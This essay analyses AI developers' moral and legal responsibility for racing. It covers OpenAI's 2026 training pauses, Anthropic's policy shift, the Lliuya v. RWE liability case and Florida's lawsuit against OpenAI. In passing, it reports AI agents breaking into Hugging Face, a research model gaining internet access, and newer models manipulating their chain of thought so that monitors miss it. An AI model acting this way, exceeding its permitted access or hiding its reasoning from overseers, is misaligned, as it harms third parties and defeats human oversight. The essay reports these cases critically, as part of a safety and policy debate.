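On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its next model, Astra, showed signs of reaching the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer while staff tested their safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

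Anthropic did not join in. Four days earlier, it had said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So OpenAI stopped part of its work while its closest rival carried on, but OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September.

The second pause was broader. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). OpenAI now runs frontier training with no live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

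These pauses disprove the claim that no laboratory can ever stop alone, but they lasted less than four weeks in total and are weak evidence about longer stops. OpenAI also had selfish reasons for them, since a company whose agents attack other companies can expect lawsuits and resignations. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A player in a prisoner's dilemma always does worse by holding back, which may not be true of a company that spends two weeks repairing its own security.

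A company with a three-month lead can stop for two weeks and still be ahead, but if it stopped for a year, it would end up nine months behind. Being unable to stop for a year without falling behind does not excuse refusing to stop for two weeks, or for two months if adequate testing takes that long.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving yourself "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting a fixed period. OpenAI needed a second pause about a month after announcing the first. It may have resumed too early, or its better monitoring may have caught an incident it would have missed before.

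### Pachocki's essay and Bessent's reply

Three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). One of his reasons was that OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to check for bad intentions. This method was becoming less reliable because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more of it without writing it down.

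This goes further than the 2023 extinction statement, which did not mention the pace of AI development. Pachocki put a time limit on the excuse, though "much longer" is vague and he did not say that OpenAI was already acting irresponsibly. A company that believes full speed will soon be irresponsible needs a better justification for it with each month that passes.

He also distinguished what OpenAI was doing from what he thought everyone should do, much as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would. OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. But he said that greatly speeding up the field, especially in the short term, was not the right choice for researchers collectively.

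Pachocki thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other people's AI, but he warned against letting this become "an excuse for recklessness". He wanted governments, auditors or international bodies to enforce safety standards that a developer must meet before it continues. In the meantime, OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Having said this, the company cannot easily claim that it is unable to hold back alone.

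Two days later, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China would not pause. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters", according to Axios. Developers can fairly cite this as a sign that their government is unwilling to coordinate a slowdown. They also have a legal reason to want its help, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output.

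But Bessent objected to a pause that would put America behind China. His objection does not apply to safety tests that every American company must pass, if the tests leave America ahead. The objection also rests on a prediction about China that the United States could test by offering a verifiable agreement.

### A proposal for limits and Anthropic's answer

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They asked the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. They wanted limits even on AI that shares human values, since people may be unable to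 control something far beyond their understanding. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

An agreement of this kind needs a way to measure ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

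(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the laboratories could agree not to go below a certain figure until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Such a limit restricts the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. A company at the limit could go on rewarding its model for writing software or breaking into computers, and the model could become far more capable without predicting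 text any better.

Kaplan's reply is better evidence of good faith than another signature would be, because rivals can compare published figures and finding a loophole helps to close it. By early December the two companies were discussing where to draw the lines, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed as the first requirement for an agreement.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to stop alone

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had promised more. It set out which safeguards the company would need as its models became more dangerous. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy included a commitment to pause if those safeguards were not ready. That commitment applied whether or not other developers did the same.

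Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

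In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

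The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| The race is close and all its rivals have strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
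| The race is close and some rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

People who worry about the race have the last row in mind. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals went on, "has not yet arisen". So it gave up a safeguard because of a prediction about its competitors, and that prediction needs the same scrutiny as its claim to make the race safer. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This is worth less than a promise, because rivals and the public can't rely on it.

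Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised Anthropic for basically giving up on hard commitments. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly, before reaching the levels it thought it could not meet alone, and a promise that a company will break under pressure isn't worth much. Keeping this one might have meant stopping for years, but a promise to stop unless you can make your product safe is meant to stop you if you can't.

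Promises that depend on rivals may also never take effect. If two laboratories each promise to adopt strong safeguards once the other has, both can keep their word forever without adopting any. To avoid this, one has to go first or both have to adopt the safeguards at the same time.

In June Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow or pause AI development. The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control* quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory is "achievable immediately but accomplishes much less", because it would only change who was in front. So Anthropic claims that stopping alone would do little good, not that it is unable to stop.

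### The duty to work for a collective solution

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended a similar position about climate change in a 2005 paper, *It's Not My Fault*. He imagines taking a gas-guzzling car for a drive on a sunny Sunday, just for fun. He considers many moral principles and finds none that convincingly shows the drive is wrong. Global warming will happen whether or not he goes, and his drive alone would not cause it.

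Sinnott-Armstrong considers an objection. Suppose five people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and three would be enough. A sixth person who joins in makes no difference, yet we would still say he helped to kill the passenger. Sinnott-Armstrong answers that the sixth person intends harm and is doing something unusual, neither of which is true of a Sunday driver. He concludes that governments have to solve the problem and that a citizen's duty is to make them do it. In his view, someone who enjoys Sunday drives while campaigning to make them illegal does better than someone who stays at home and thinks that is enough.

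Developers who race while asking for a law against racing seem to be following this advice exactly. But the argument works for drivers because there are so many of them and driving is so ordinary. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, which by Sinnott-Armstrong's own test makes them more like the people pushing the car, although they do not want anyone to die. Each company also has far more influence on the outcome than a driver does. Even in the crowded race of the 2013 Oxford model, one careful team lowers the chance of disaster a little.

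Marion Hourdequin replied to Sinnott-Armstrong in *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations* (2010). She argued that a person of integrity who works for a collective solution will also try to live by it, and that one person's restraint can influence what others do.

Hourdequin's point about integrity has limits. A rich woman can campaign for higher taxes without sending the government extra money, and few people would call her a hypocrite, because her money alone would change very little. But a developer's next model might itself cause the disaster that the law is meant to prevent. Hourdequin's point about influence is also more persuasive for AI than for driving. Few people notice a driver who stays at home, but OpenAI's first pause made the news on the day the company disclosed it. It seems to follow that a developer should both seek an agreement and take the precautions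 it can manage alone.

### Asking for rules while lobbying against them

Even on Sinnott-Armstrong's view, a developer has to work for the collective solution, and critics doubt that OpenAI does. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, which Axios reported, was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. That same week, Pachocki had suggested using outside auditors to enforce safety standards.

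Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, had made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) in April about the lobbying that OpenAI executives led through Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports industry-friendly policies. Brockman, who later put his name to the proposal for limits on superintelligence, was the committee's biggest donor.

OpenAI has some answers. In June it said that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Ball told Axios that the company was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, which no government had yet required. Calvin himself called OpenAI's April policy paper "a real improvement" and liked its ideas on auditing and incident reporting.

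A company may also oppose a particular law without opposing regulation. It might sincerely prefer one national audit requirement to a different one in every state. If that is OpenAI's position, it should be able to name a bill it supports and show that it has lobbied as hard for that bill as it did against the others. Ball's answer about incident reports doesn't explain why the company resisted mandatory audits. If OpenAI helped defeat the kind of rule it says would make slowing down possible, it cannot use the absence of that rule as an excuse.

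Anthropic faces a different suspicion, that its warnings are sales tactics. It endorsed the July petition as a company, and its new policy includes plans to argue for industry-wide rules. But it reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before it called for a coordinated pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from Shanghai, drew attention to the timing. If Chinese experts see American warnings this way, an agreement that includes China will be harder to reach.

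### Why rivals may not believe a warning

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) treats this suspicion as a cause of delay in its own right. In the model, two competing laboratories each have a private early warning system, such as a set of tests for dangerous behaviour. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Each laboratory gains if the other slows down, so each has reason to suspect that the other's evidence exaggerates the risk.

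Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. A dangerous model fails any given test half the time, and a safe one fails a tenth of the time. If A and B choose one test in advance and the model fails it, B should raise its estimate to 56 per cent. But if A runs ten tests and shows B only the worst result, a failure is much weaker evidence, because even a safe model has a 65 per cent chance of failing at least one of the ten. B should then raise its estimate only to 28 per cent, so A has made its warning less convincing by showing only the most frightening result.

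The model's other main result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past, so it may take more to get people out of a situation than to keep them from entering it. In the trap, laboratories that fear losing their place in the race set too high a risk threshold for acting, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evidence suggests each laboratory's models have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each laboratory. A safety project that removes the danger from a laboratory's own models is therefore worth 20 to it. The laboratory loses 10 by doing the project if its rival does one too, but 30 if the rival uses the time to get ahead. Both would gain by acting together, but neither will act alone until the risk from its own models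 passes 30 per cent.

Both laboratories in this example have seen the evidence, so neither is ignorant. The trap explains why they don't act, but it doesn't excuse them, because each could offer to start its project when the other does. A developer that says nobody would have believed its warnings should be able to show that it let others check them, for example by agreeing on tests in advance or giving outside reviewers its full results. Anthropic's new policy requires outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances, which helps a little.

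According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. Rivals therefore have the most reason to doubt a company that is far ahead, because they can't yet build an AI system like the one it is warning about. But that company is also in the best position to act on the warning without them.

### Whether precautions and advocacy cancel responsibility

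The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* held developers primarily responsible despite the competitive pressure on them. On average, they gave the effects of that pressure a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. They also named race pressure and the advantage of being first among the factors behind the most severe risks. Their scale for responsibility took account of what an actor ought to do, what it can do and how much it contributes to the harm.

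The report argues that voluntary action by developers is not enough, which supports the companies' request for rules. But the experts also thought that practical, cost-effective measures by organisations and governments would lower the chance of a catastrophe from competition to about 7 per cent. These estimates are opinions, not measured frequencies, but if they are roughly right, much of the danger can be avoided without ending the race.

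A developer that takes such measures may be less to blame if something still goes wrong. Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue this in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, which concerns civilian AI that combatants adapt for war. They hold developers responsible for any use they could reasonably have foreseen, intended or not, but argue that developers can reduce or even eliminate this responsibility by taking steps against the foreseeable harm. They suggest testing how much a system helps people without military expertise, putting hidden marks in models so that investigators can trace them, and monitoring and reporting dangerous uses.

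The word "eliminate" seems too strong when the remaining risk is large. If a factory owner filters out half the poison in the water he releases, he has done something good, but he is still responsible for the other half. Pachocki's essay suggests that AI developers are in this position, since he thought even OpenAI's improved methods would not justify developing AI at full speed for long.

Campaigning for an agreement differs from the steps that Trusilo and Danks recommend, because it makes nobody safer unless it succeeds. Suppose a company's racing adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and a joint slowdown would cut that risk from 10 to 5 per cent. If the company's campaign makes the slowdown 1 percentage point more likely, it lowers the risk by 0.05 points, half of what the racing adds. To offset the racing, the campaign would have to make the slowdown 2 points more likely.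 A powerful company might exceed that, and its campaign would then do more good than its racing did harm.

Even so, a developer could slow down while it campaigns, unless slowing down would make it lose the influence that makes its campaign effective. Developers often say that it would. OpenAI's experience suggests that short pauses, at least, do not take away that influence. Two months after its second pause, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry and received a detailed answer from Anthropic within four days.

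## Lliuya v. RWE: a court decides on foresight, a small share and a low probability

Companies that burn coal defend themselves much as AI developers do, by saying that many others contributed to the harm, that their own share changed little, and that only governments can solve the problem. A German court considered these arguments in May 2025, in a claim by Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, against the energy company RWE. Lliuya lost, but the judges rejected most of RWE's defence.

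Lliuya's house is in Huaraz, about 25 kilometres below Palcacocha, a lake in the Andes fed by glacial meltwater. In 1941 the lake burst through its natural dam and the flood killed several thousand people. By February 2016 it held 17.4 million cubic metres of water, compared with 10 to 12 million before the 1941 flood. Lliuya argued that greenhouse gases had warmed the region, melted the ice and made another flood more likely. He sued RWE in 2015, asking it to pay part of the cost of protecting his property, in proportion to its share of the world's emissions. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts the sum at roughly €17,000.

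Lliuya relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners act against anyone who is interfering with their property or is about to. A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. On appeal, Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, first decided that the facts Lliuya alleged would make RWE liable if true, and then took evidence on whether his house was in danger. Its conclusions about RWE's part in the danger therefore rest largely on facts that Lliuya never had to prove.

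### One emitter among many

The Essen judges had reasoned that the danger would still exist without RWE's emissions, so RWE had not caused it. The Hamm judges asked instead whether the danger would be as great. On Lliuya's account, every fraction of a degree melts more ice, so the flood risk would be smaller without RWE's emissions. If so, the emissions were necessary for the danger to be as great as it was, though not sufficient. The Hamm test seems better, because the Essen test, applied to each emitter in turn, would clear them all and leave the danger with no human cause.

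RWE also said its share was too small to matter. Lliuya first put it at 0.47 per cent, and later at 0.38 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide emissions since 1965. Industry accounts for about 63 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions, so RWE's share of the total was just under 0.24 per cent. The judges compared these figures with other companies' shares, not with total emissions. In the study Lliuya used, every emitter's share was below 3.6 per cent, and RWE ranked 23rd of 81. Its share was just over a tenth of the largest, and the judges considered that significant.

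The comparison also gave the court an answer to RWE's warning that everybody would soon be suing everybody else. The average German causes about 10.3 tonnes of emissions a year, while RWE reported 164 million tonnes for 2013, about as much as 16 million Germans. The judges could therefore treat RWE's contribution as significant without making every driver liable.

RWE had other arguments that AI developers might borrow. It said that Germany needs energy. The judges agreed, but said this did not mean RWE had to supply it or burn fossil fuels to do so. They added that neither Germany's need nor RWE's official permits could oblige a Peruvian who got none of the electricity to put up with damage to his property. They also rejected the argument that only politics can deal with climate change, because it would turn owners away before any court had examined their claims, and they saw no basis for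 that in law.

### When RWE could have foreseen the harm

Under German law, RWE could be liable only if its emissions were likely to lead to this kind of harm in the ordinary course of events. To decide this, the judges asked what an "optimal observer" in RWE's position could have recognised when the company released the gas. It would not be enough that the danger was obvious by the time Lliuya sued, they explained, because people could then be liable for acts that proved harmful a century later, even if there had been no sign of danger when they acted.

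Lliuya argued that the harm was foreseeable from the early twentieth century, or at the latest from 1988, when governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. RWE argued for the mid-1980s or later. The judges chose the mid-1960s. They cited the American scientist Charles Keeling, whose measurements from 1958 on showed carbon dioxide building up in the air. They also cited a White House report of November 1965, in which Keeling and four colleagues described likely effects such as melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1971 the German Physical Society warned of irreversible global consequences if industry and population kept growing unchecked.

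The judges said that a company of RWE's size must keep up with scientific conferences and the whole international literature in its field, and that it cannot excuse itself by saying the science was complicated.

The mid-1960s date is open to criticism. The judges treated the state of knowledge as a matter of public record that needed no proof, and the 1971 warning came too late to support that date. It is also a lot to expect a German electricity company to have studied an appendix to an American government report. But the judges said that even if the harm became foreseeable only in the 1980s or in 1992, RWE could still be liable for what it emitted afterwards. They left open whether those emissions alone would be a large enough share.

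By this standard, a leading AI developer could hardly claim to have missed the 2013 Oxford model or the 2019 paper by OpenAI's own researchers. But what an imaginary optimal observer could have recognised is not evidence of what RWE's managers believed. There is more direct evidence of what AI developers' leaders believed, because Altman and Amodei signed warnings.

### Why a 1 per cent chance was not enough

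Lliuya was asking for protection from a flood that had not happened, so he had to prove that the threat was serious and concrete. The judges looked 30 years ahead. They did not think anyone could forecast the state of the lake beyond that, and they thought a shorter period would be wrong when a flood might destroy a house.

Two court-appointed engineers, Rolf Katzenbach and Johannes Hübl, studied what would happen if ice or rock fell into the lake. They estimated how often this would cause a wave at least 20 metres high, big enough for water to reach the house. If such a wave comes once in *T* years on average, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − (1 − 1/*T*)³⁰.

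| Average time between such events | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|
| 300 years (what Lliuya's experts thought should count as a danger) | 9.5% |
| 1,000 years (the engineers' limit in their written reports) | 3% |
| 3,000 years (their estimate at the hearing in March 2025) | 1% |

Even in that event, the engineers expected no more than 20 centimetres of water at the house, too little to threaten the structure. A destructive flood was even less likely. Lliuya wanted the court to multiply the 1 per cent by two to four, because a warming climate makes the slopes less stable. The judges replied that the result would still be too low, and well below the level his own experts had proposed. Columbia Law School notes that critics have found this part of the ruling too restrictive.

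One of Lliuya's experts, Haeberli, had estimated a much higher chance, about 30 per cent, that a large rockfall would strike near the lake within 30 years. He took the rate of large rockfalls in the Alps and adjusted it for the size of the area and for climate change. The engineers objected that he had not examined the rock at Palcacocha, and calculated that his method gave only 5.6 per cent with the right data. But their own evidence was incomplete, because they had neither the permits nor the money to drill into the slopes and find out whether frozen ground there was thawing. Since Lliuya had to prove the danger, this uncertainty counted against him.

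A similar rule would make it very hard to stop an AI developer in advance. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is higher than any probability the engineers found at Palcacocha. But the judges rejected Haeberli's calculation for ignoring local conditions, and they would probably not accept a researcher's opinion about a technology that does not yet exist. The Hamm court required the person in danger to prove that the risk was large, whereas Häggström would put the burden of proof on developers.

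A 1 per cent risk could still support a claim in another case, because the judges declined to name a minimum and said that the more important the threatened right, the less probability a claimant has to show. Lliuya's claim was mainly about property, whereas an AI catastrophe would threaten lives. The judges also distinguished his case from a 1988 one in which an exploding lemonade bottle partly blinded someone in one eye. The chance of such an accident was below 0.1 per cent, but the manufacturer kept making bottles, so accidents kept happening. A developer that releases one model after another to millions of people is more like that manufacturer than like RWE.

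A low probability is also a weaker defence once the harm has occurred. If a flood did wreck Lliuya's house, RWE could not defend itself merely by saying that the flood had been unlikely. In discussing causation, the judges cited an older decision that treated a vaccination as the legal cause of a patient's death, although the chance of dying from it was below 0.01 per cent.

### Liability without fault

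Lliuya did not have to show that RWE had done anything wrong. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that under section 1004, whoever interferes with property must bear the cost of removing the interference, regardless of fault. The judges quoted the drafters of the code, who wrote that it makes no difference whether the person acted intentionally, negligently or in neither way. Germany's highest civil court has applied the same section to the owner of a garden pond with noisy frogs, who can be expected to deal with the noise without being blamed for it.

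RWE had obeyed the laws on emissions, but the judges held that this did not settle the matter, because they had to decide whether Lliuya must tolerate the effects, not whether RWE had acted unlawfully. They considered what RWE could have foreseen only to keep liability within reasonable bounds. They did not decide whether the company was reckless or even careless, so it would be a mistake to cite the ruling, which is about who should pay for protection, as a finding of guilt. A developer could lose a case like this without being at fault, or win despite being reckless because the claimant could not prove a big enough danger.

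Each side claimed victory. RWE (2025) said that an attempt to create a precedent had failed, while Germanwatch, which campaigns on climate policy, said in *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025) that the judges had made legal history. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out that the court's statements about liability do not bind other courts, because Lliuya lost on other grounds. That is correct, but the judges would not have spent years investigating a lake in Peru if they had thought the claim had no chance in law.

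*Haftung für globale Emissionen?* (2025), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, reports that two other German appeal courts, in Munich and Stuttgart, rejected climate claims because the companies had not broken any law. The Hamm judges expressly disagreed, but refused leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could have settled the question. The idea of making a company pay for its share has also spread beyond Germany. Four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari have sued the Swiss cement company Holcim over a share of 0.42 per cent.

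### Excusable ignorance

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about who should pay for emissions people released before they knew the danger. Simon Caney, in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005), accepted that many past emitters may have had a good excuse, but not for emissions after 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. Although there had been warnings long before then, the case for 1990 is that the report gave governments and the public a joint assessment by a large body of experts, so they no longer had to find and judge scattered scientific papers for themselves.

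The two dates are compatible, because the general public could reasonably be expected to know from 1990, while the Hamm judges thought a large energy company could have known from the mid-1960s. Liability starting at the later date would still cover a large share of emissions, since people have released more than half of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1990.

Derek Bell, however, argued in *Global Climate Justice, Historic Emissions, and Excusable Ignorance* (2011) that people whose ignorance excuses them from blame for their emissions can still owe something for them. If a guest leaves a restaurant in someone else's coat by mistake and ruins it in the rain, he isn't a thief, but he should pay for the coat, because otherwise its owner would bear the cost of his mistake.

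One could object that making people pay for harm nobody could have foreseen is also unfair, because they had no chance to avoid it. Axel Gosseries addressed this objection in *Historical Emissions and Free-Riding* (2004). He argued that people who still benefit from earlier emissions, while others suffer from them, are free-riding even if the emitters were blameless. On this view, they owe up to the amount they gained. If an activity earned €50 million and did €80 million of unforeseeable harm, those who kept the profits would owe up to €50 million. Caney assigned the remaining costs to the people best able to pay them.

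The Hamm judges took a position between these views. They held that RWE could be liable without being at fault, but not for emissions whose effects even an optimal observer could not have foreseen.

AI developers can plead ignorance less plausibly than coal companies can. Much of the carbon dioxide now in the air was emitted before 1990, but developers trained all of today's leading models after the open letters of 2023. If one of these models causes a disaster of the kind those letters described, its developer won't be able to argue that much of its contribution came before the warnings.

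### Measuring a share of the race

Some of the Hamm court's answers would also apply to AI. A developer could not escape liability just by pointing to its rivals, or by saying that society needs AI, because society may not need it from that company or at that speed. Its contribution would also look large compared with those of others, since few companies train frontier models.

The size of the contribution is much harder to establish. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted, so one can add up the tonnes and give each company a percentage. Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2017) said Lliuya would have to prove, among other things, that RWE's share was measurable and calculable. Nobody has a comparable measure for an AI race. Counting computing power would assign a larger share to a careful company than to a reckless one with fewer chips.

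The developers' shares of the risk may not even add up to the total. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2 per cent if neither of two laboratories races, and 10 per cent if either or both do. When both race, the chance would still be 10 per cent if one of them had not, so neither seems to have added any of the extra 8 points. Now suppose the chance is 10 per cent only if both race, and 2 per cent otherwise. Each laboratory then seems to have added all 8 points, so their shares add up to 16. A developer whose safety research reduced the risk by more than its racing raised it would have a negative share, which is impossible for a company that only emits carbon dioxide.

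The causal chain also differs. The Hamm judges stressed that once RWE had released the gas, the rest followed from the laws of physics, without anyone else's intervention. RWE disputed this, and the uncertainty about the frozen ground shows that not every local effect is predictable, even when the physics is settled. In an AI race, a developer that pressures its rivals does harm only if they respond by taking less care.

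When a defendant causes harm through other people's decisions, German courts look for a further reason to hold the defendant responsible. For example, the defendant may have set events in motion, controlled the danger or profited from it. The judges thought RWE would meet this test for responsibility too. An AI developer profits from the race and helps to drive it, but it does not control what its rivals do.

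Peruvian authorities could have lowered the lake but kept it higher to store drinking water. The judges did not have to decide whether RWE was responsible for that choice, but said they would have held that it was not. A developer could similarly argue that it is not responsible for a rival's decision to skip a safety test, even if competition made that decision more likely. This argument would not help a developer that skipped the test itself and whose own model then did the harm.

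## Florida v. OpenAI: a chief executive's own warnings used as evidence

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 and quoted them to try to show what they actually knew, whereas the Hamm judges asked what an imaginary observer could have known about burning coal in the 1960s. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Altman had warned about AI for years, so he knew that ChatGPT was dangerous and sold it anyway. But his warnings were mostly about extinction, engineered diseases and hacking, while the state is suing mainly over suicides, violence, addiction and cognitive decline.

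No court has tried these allegations. Florida pleads the defendants' public statements from its own knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief", meaning it believes the rest but has yet to prove it. Much of what it alleges about events inside OpenAI comes from news reports, especially an April 2026 New Yorker article.

### The ten counts

The first four counts rely on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law. The other six rely mostly on rules that judges developed.

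| Count | Claim | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practices | OpenAI sold a dangerous product without adequate tests, warnings or age checks |
| 2 | Unconscionable practices | It offered the product, even to children, on take-it-or-leave-it terms |
| 3 | Deceptive practices | It called ChatGPT safe, capable and well tested when it was not |
| 4 | Unfair practices (children's data) | It collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
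| 5 | Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care in designing and testing ChatGPT |
| 6 | Gross negligence | It consciously disregarded a great danger to life |
| 7 | Strict liability for defective design | ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits and are greater than users expect |
| 8 | Strict liability for failure to warn | Users got no adequate warning of self-harm, violence or addiction |
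| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| 10 | Public nuisance | ChatGPT endangers public health and safety in Florida |

Florida brings every count except the ninth against both Altman and OpenAI. It has to show that Altman took part in any wrongdoing, because running the company does not by itself make him liable. Florida alleges that he personally chose which features went into ChatGPT, directed its safety policies, and overruled staff who wanted more time to test one model.

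Florida wants damages, court orders, and up to $10,000 for each wilful breach of the consumer law. It says tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a court counted one wilful breach for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

A breach is wilful under this law if the defendant "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so Florida can win penalties without proving what Altman believed. His warnings matter most to the gross negligence count, in which the state alleges a conscious disregard for life and may ask for punitive damages.

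### The remarks and warnings that Florida quotes

In paragraphs 157 to 171, Florida argues that OpenAI and Altman knew of the dangers and ignored them. The first quotation is from June 2015, six months before OpenAI announced its founding, when Altman told an interviewer that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds a lot like a joke, but Florida insists that this attitude "is no joke". Elsewhere the state quotes a plainly serious blog post from February 2015, in which Altman wrote that a superhuman machine might kill us all without being evil, while pursuing some other goal.

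Florida also quotes a 2023 news report in which Altman explained why people should be nervous about AI, giving the examples of an AI that could design new pathogens and one that could hack into computer systems. The state then lists his survival supplies, including guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, as preparations in case "A.I. attacks us". Altman first gave that list to The New Yorker in 2016, and he had an engineered virus and nuclear war in mind as well as AI. Florida does not quote the extinction statement he signed in 2023.

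The complaint's next paragraphs are about motive. Page Hedley, a former ethics adviser at OpenAI, had outlined how countries might avoid an AI arms race. Florida alleges that Greg Brockman suggested playing world powers off against each other instead, perhaps in a bidding war. In 2017 Brockman also asked himself in his diary what would take him to $1 billion. The diary entry shows at most that he wanted money, and it isn't evidence that he knew a chatbot might encourage a suicide.

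OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is more useful to Florida than the chief executive's warnings. In it, the company wrote that the model might respond to unsafe requests with undesirable content, "such as giving advice on committing crimes". Florida concludes that OpenAI had known for years that its product could help criminals.

The state also alleges several warnings from inside the company. Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control superhuman AI, told the board that OpenAI put products and revenue first and safety third. OpenAI had promised that team 20 per cent of its computing power and, according to the complaint, gave it 1 or 2 per cent. Florida says that in December 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, when the panel had not approved some of them. It also says that in 2023 he cited legal advice that a new model needed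 no safety review, and that OpenAI's general counsel did not know where he had got that idea.

Another allegation concerns OpenAI's charter promise to help a rival that was about to build AGI. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted Microsoft's billion-dollar investment to include a similar commitment. Florida alleges that Altman agreed, that the provision disappeared as the deal closed, and that he then denied it had existed. If that is true, OpenAI understood what it might have to give up to keep its promise, and chose the investment instead.

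### The launch of GPT-4o

Florida's most detailed allegation about the race concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI learned early that year that Google planned to release a new model in the spring, and moved its own launch to the day before Google's. Florida says that properly testing GPT-4o, which could process text, images and sound, would have taken months, and that OpenAI spent a week on it. Safety staff demanded more time, and Altman allegedly overruled them. One employee said that the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

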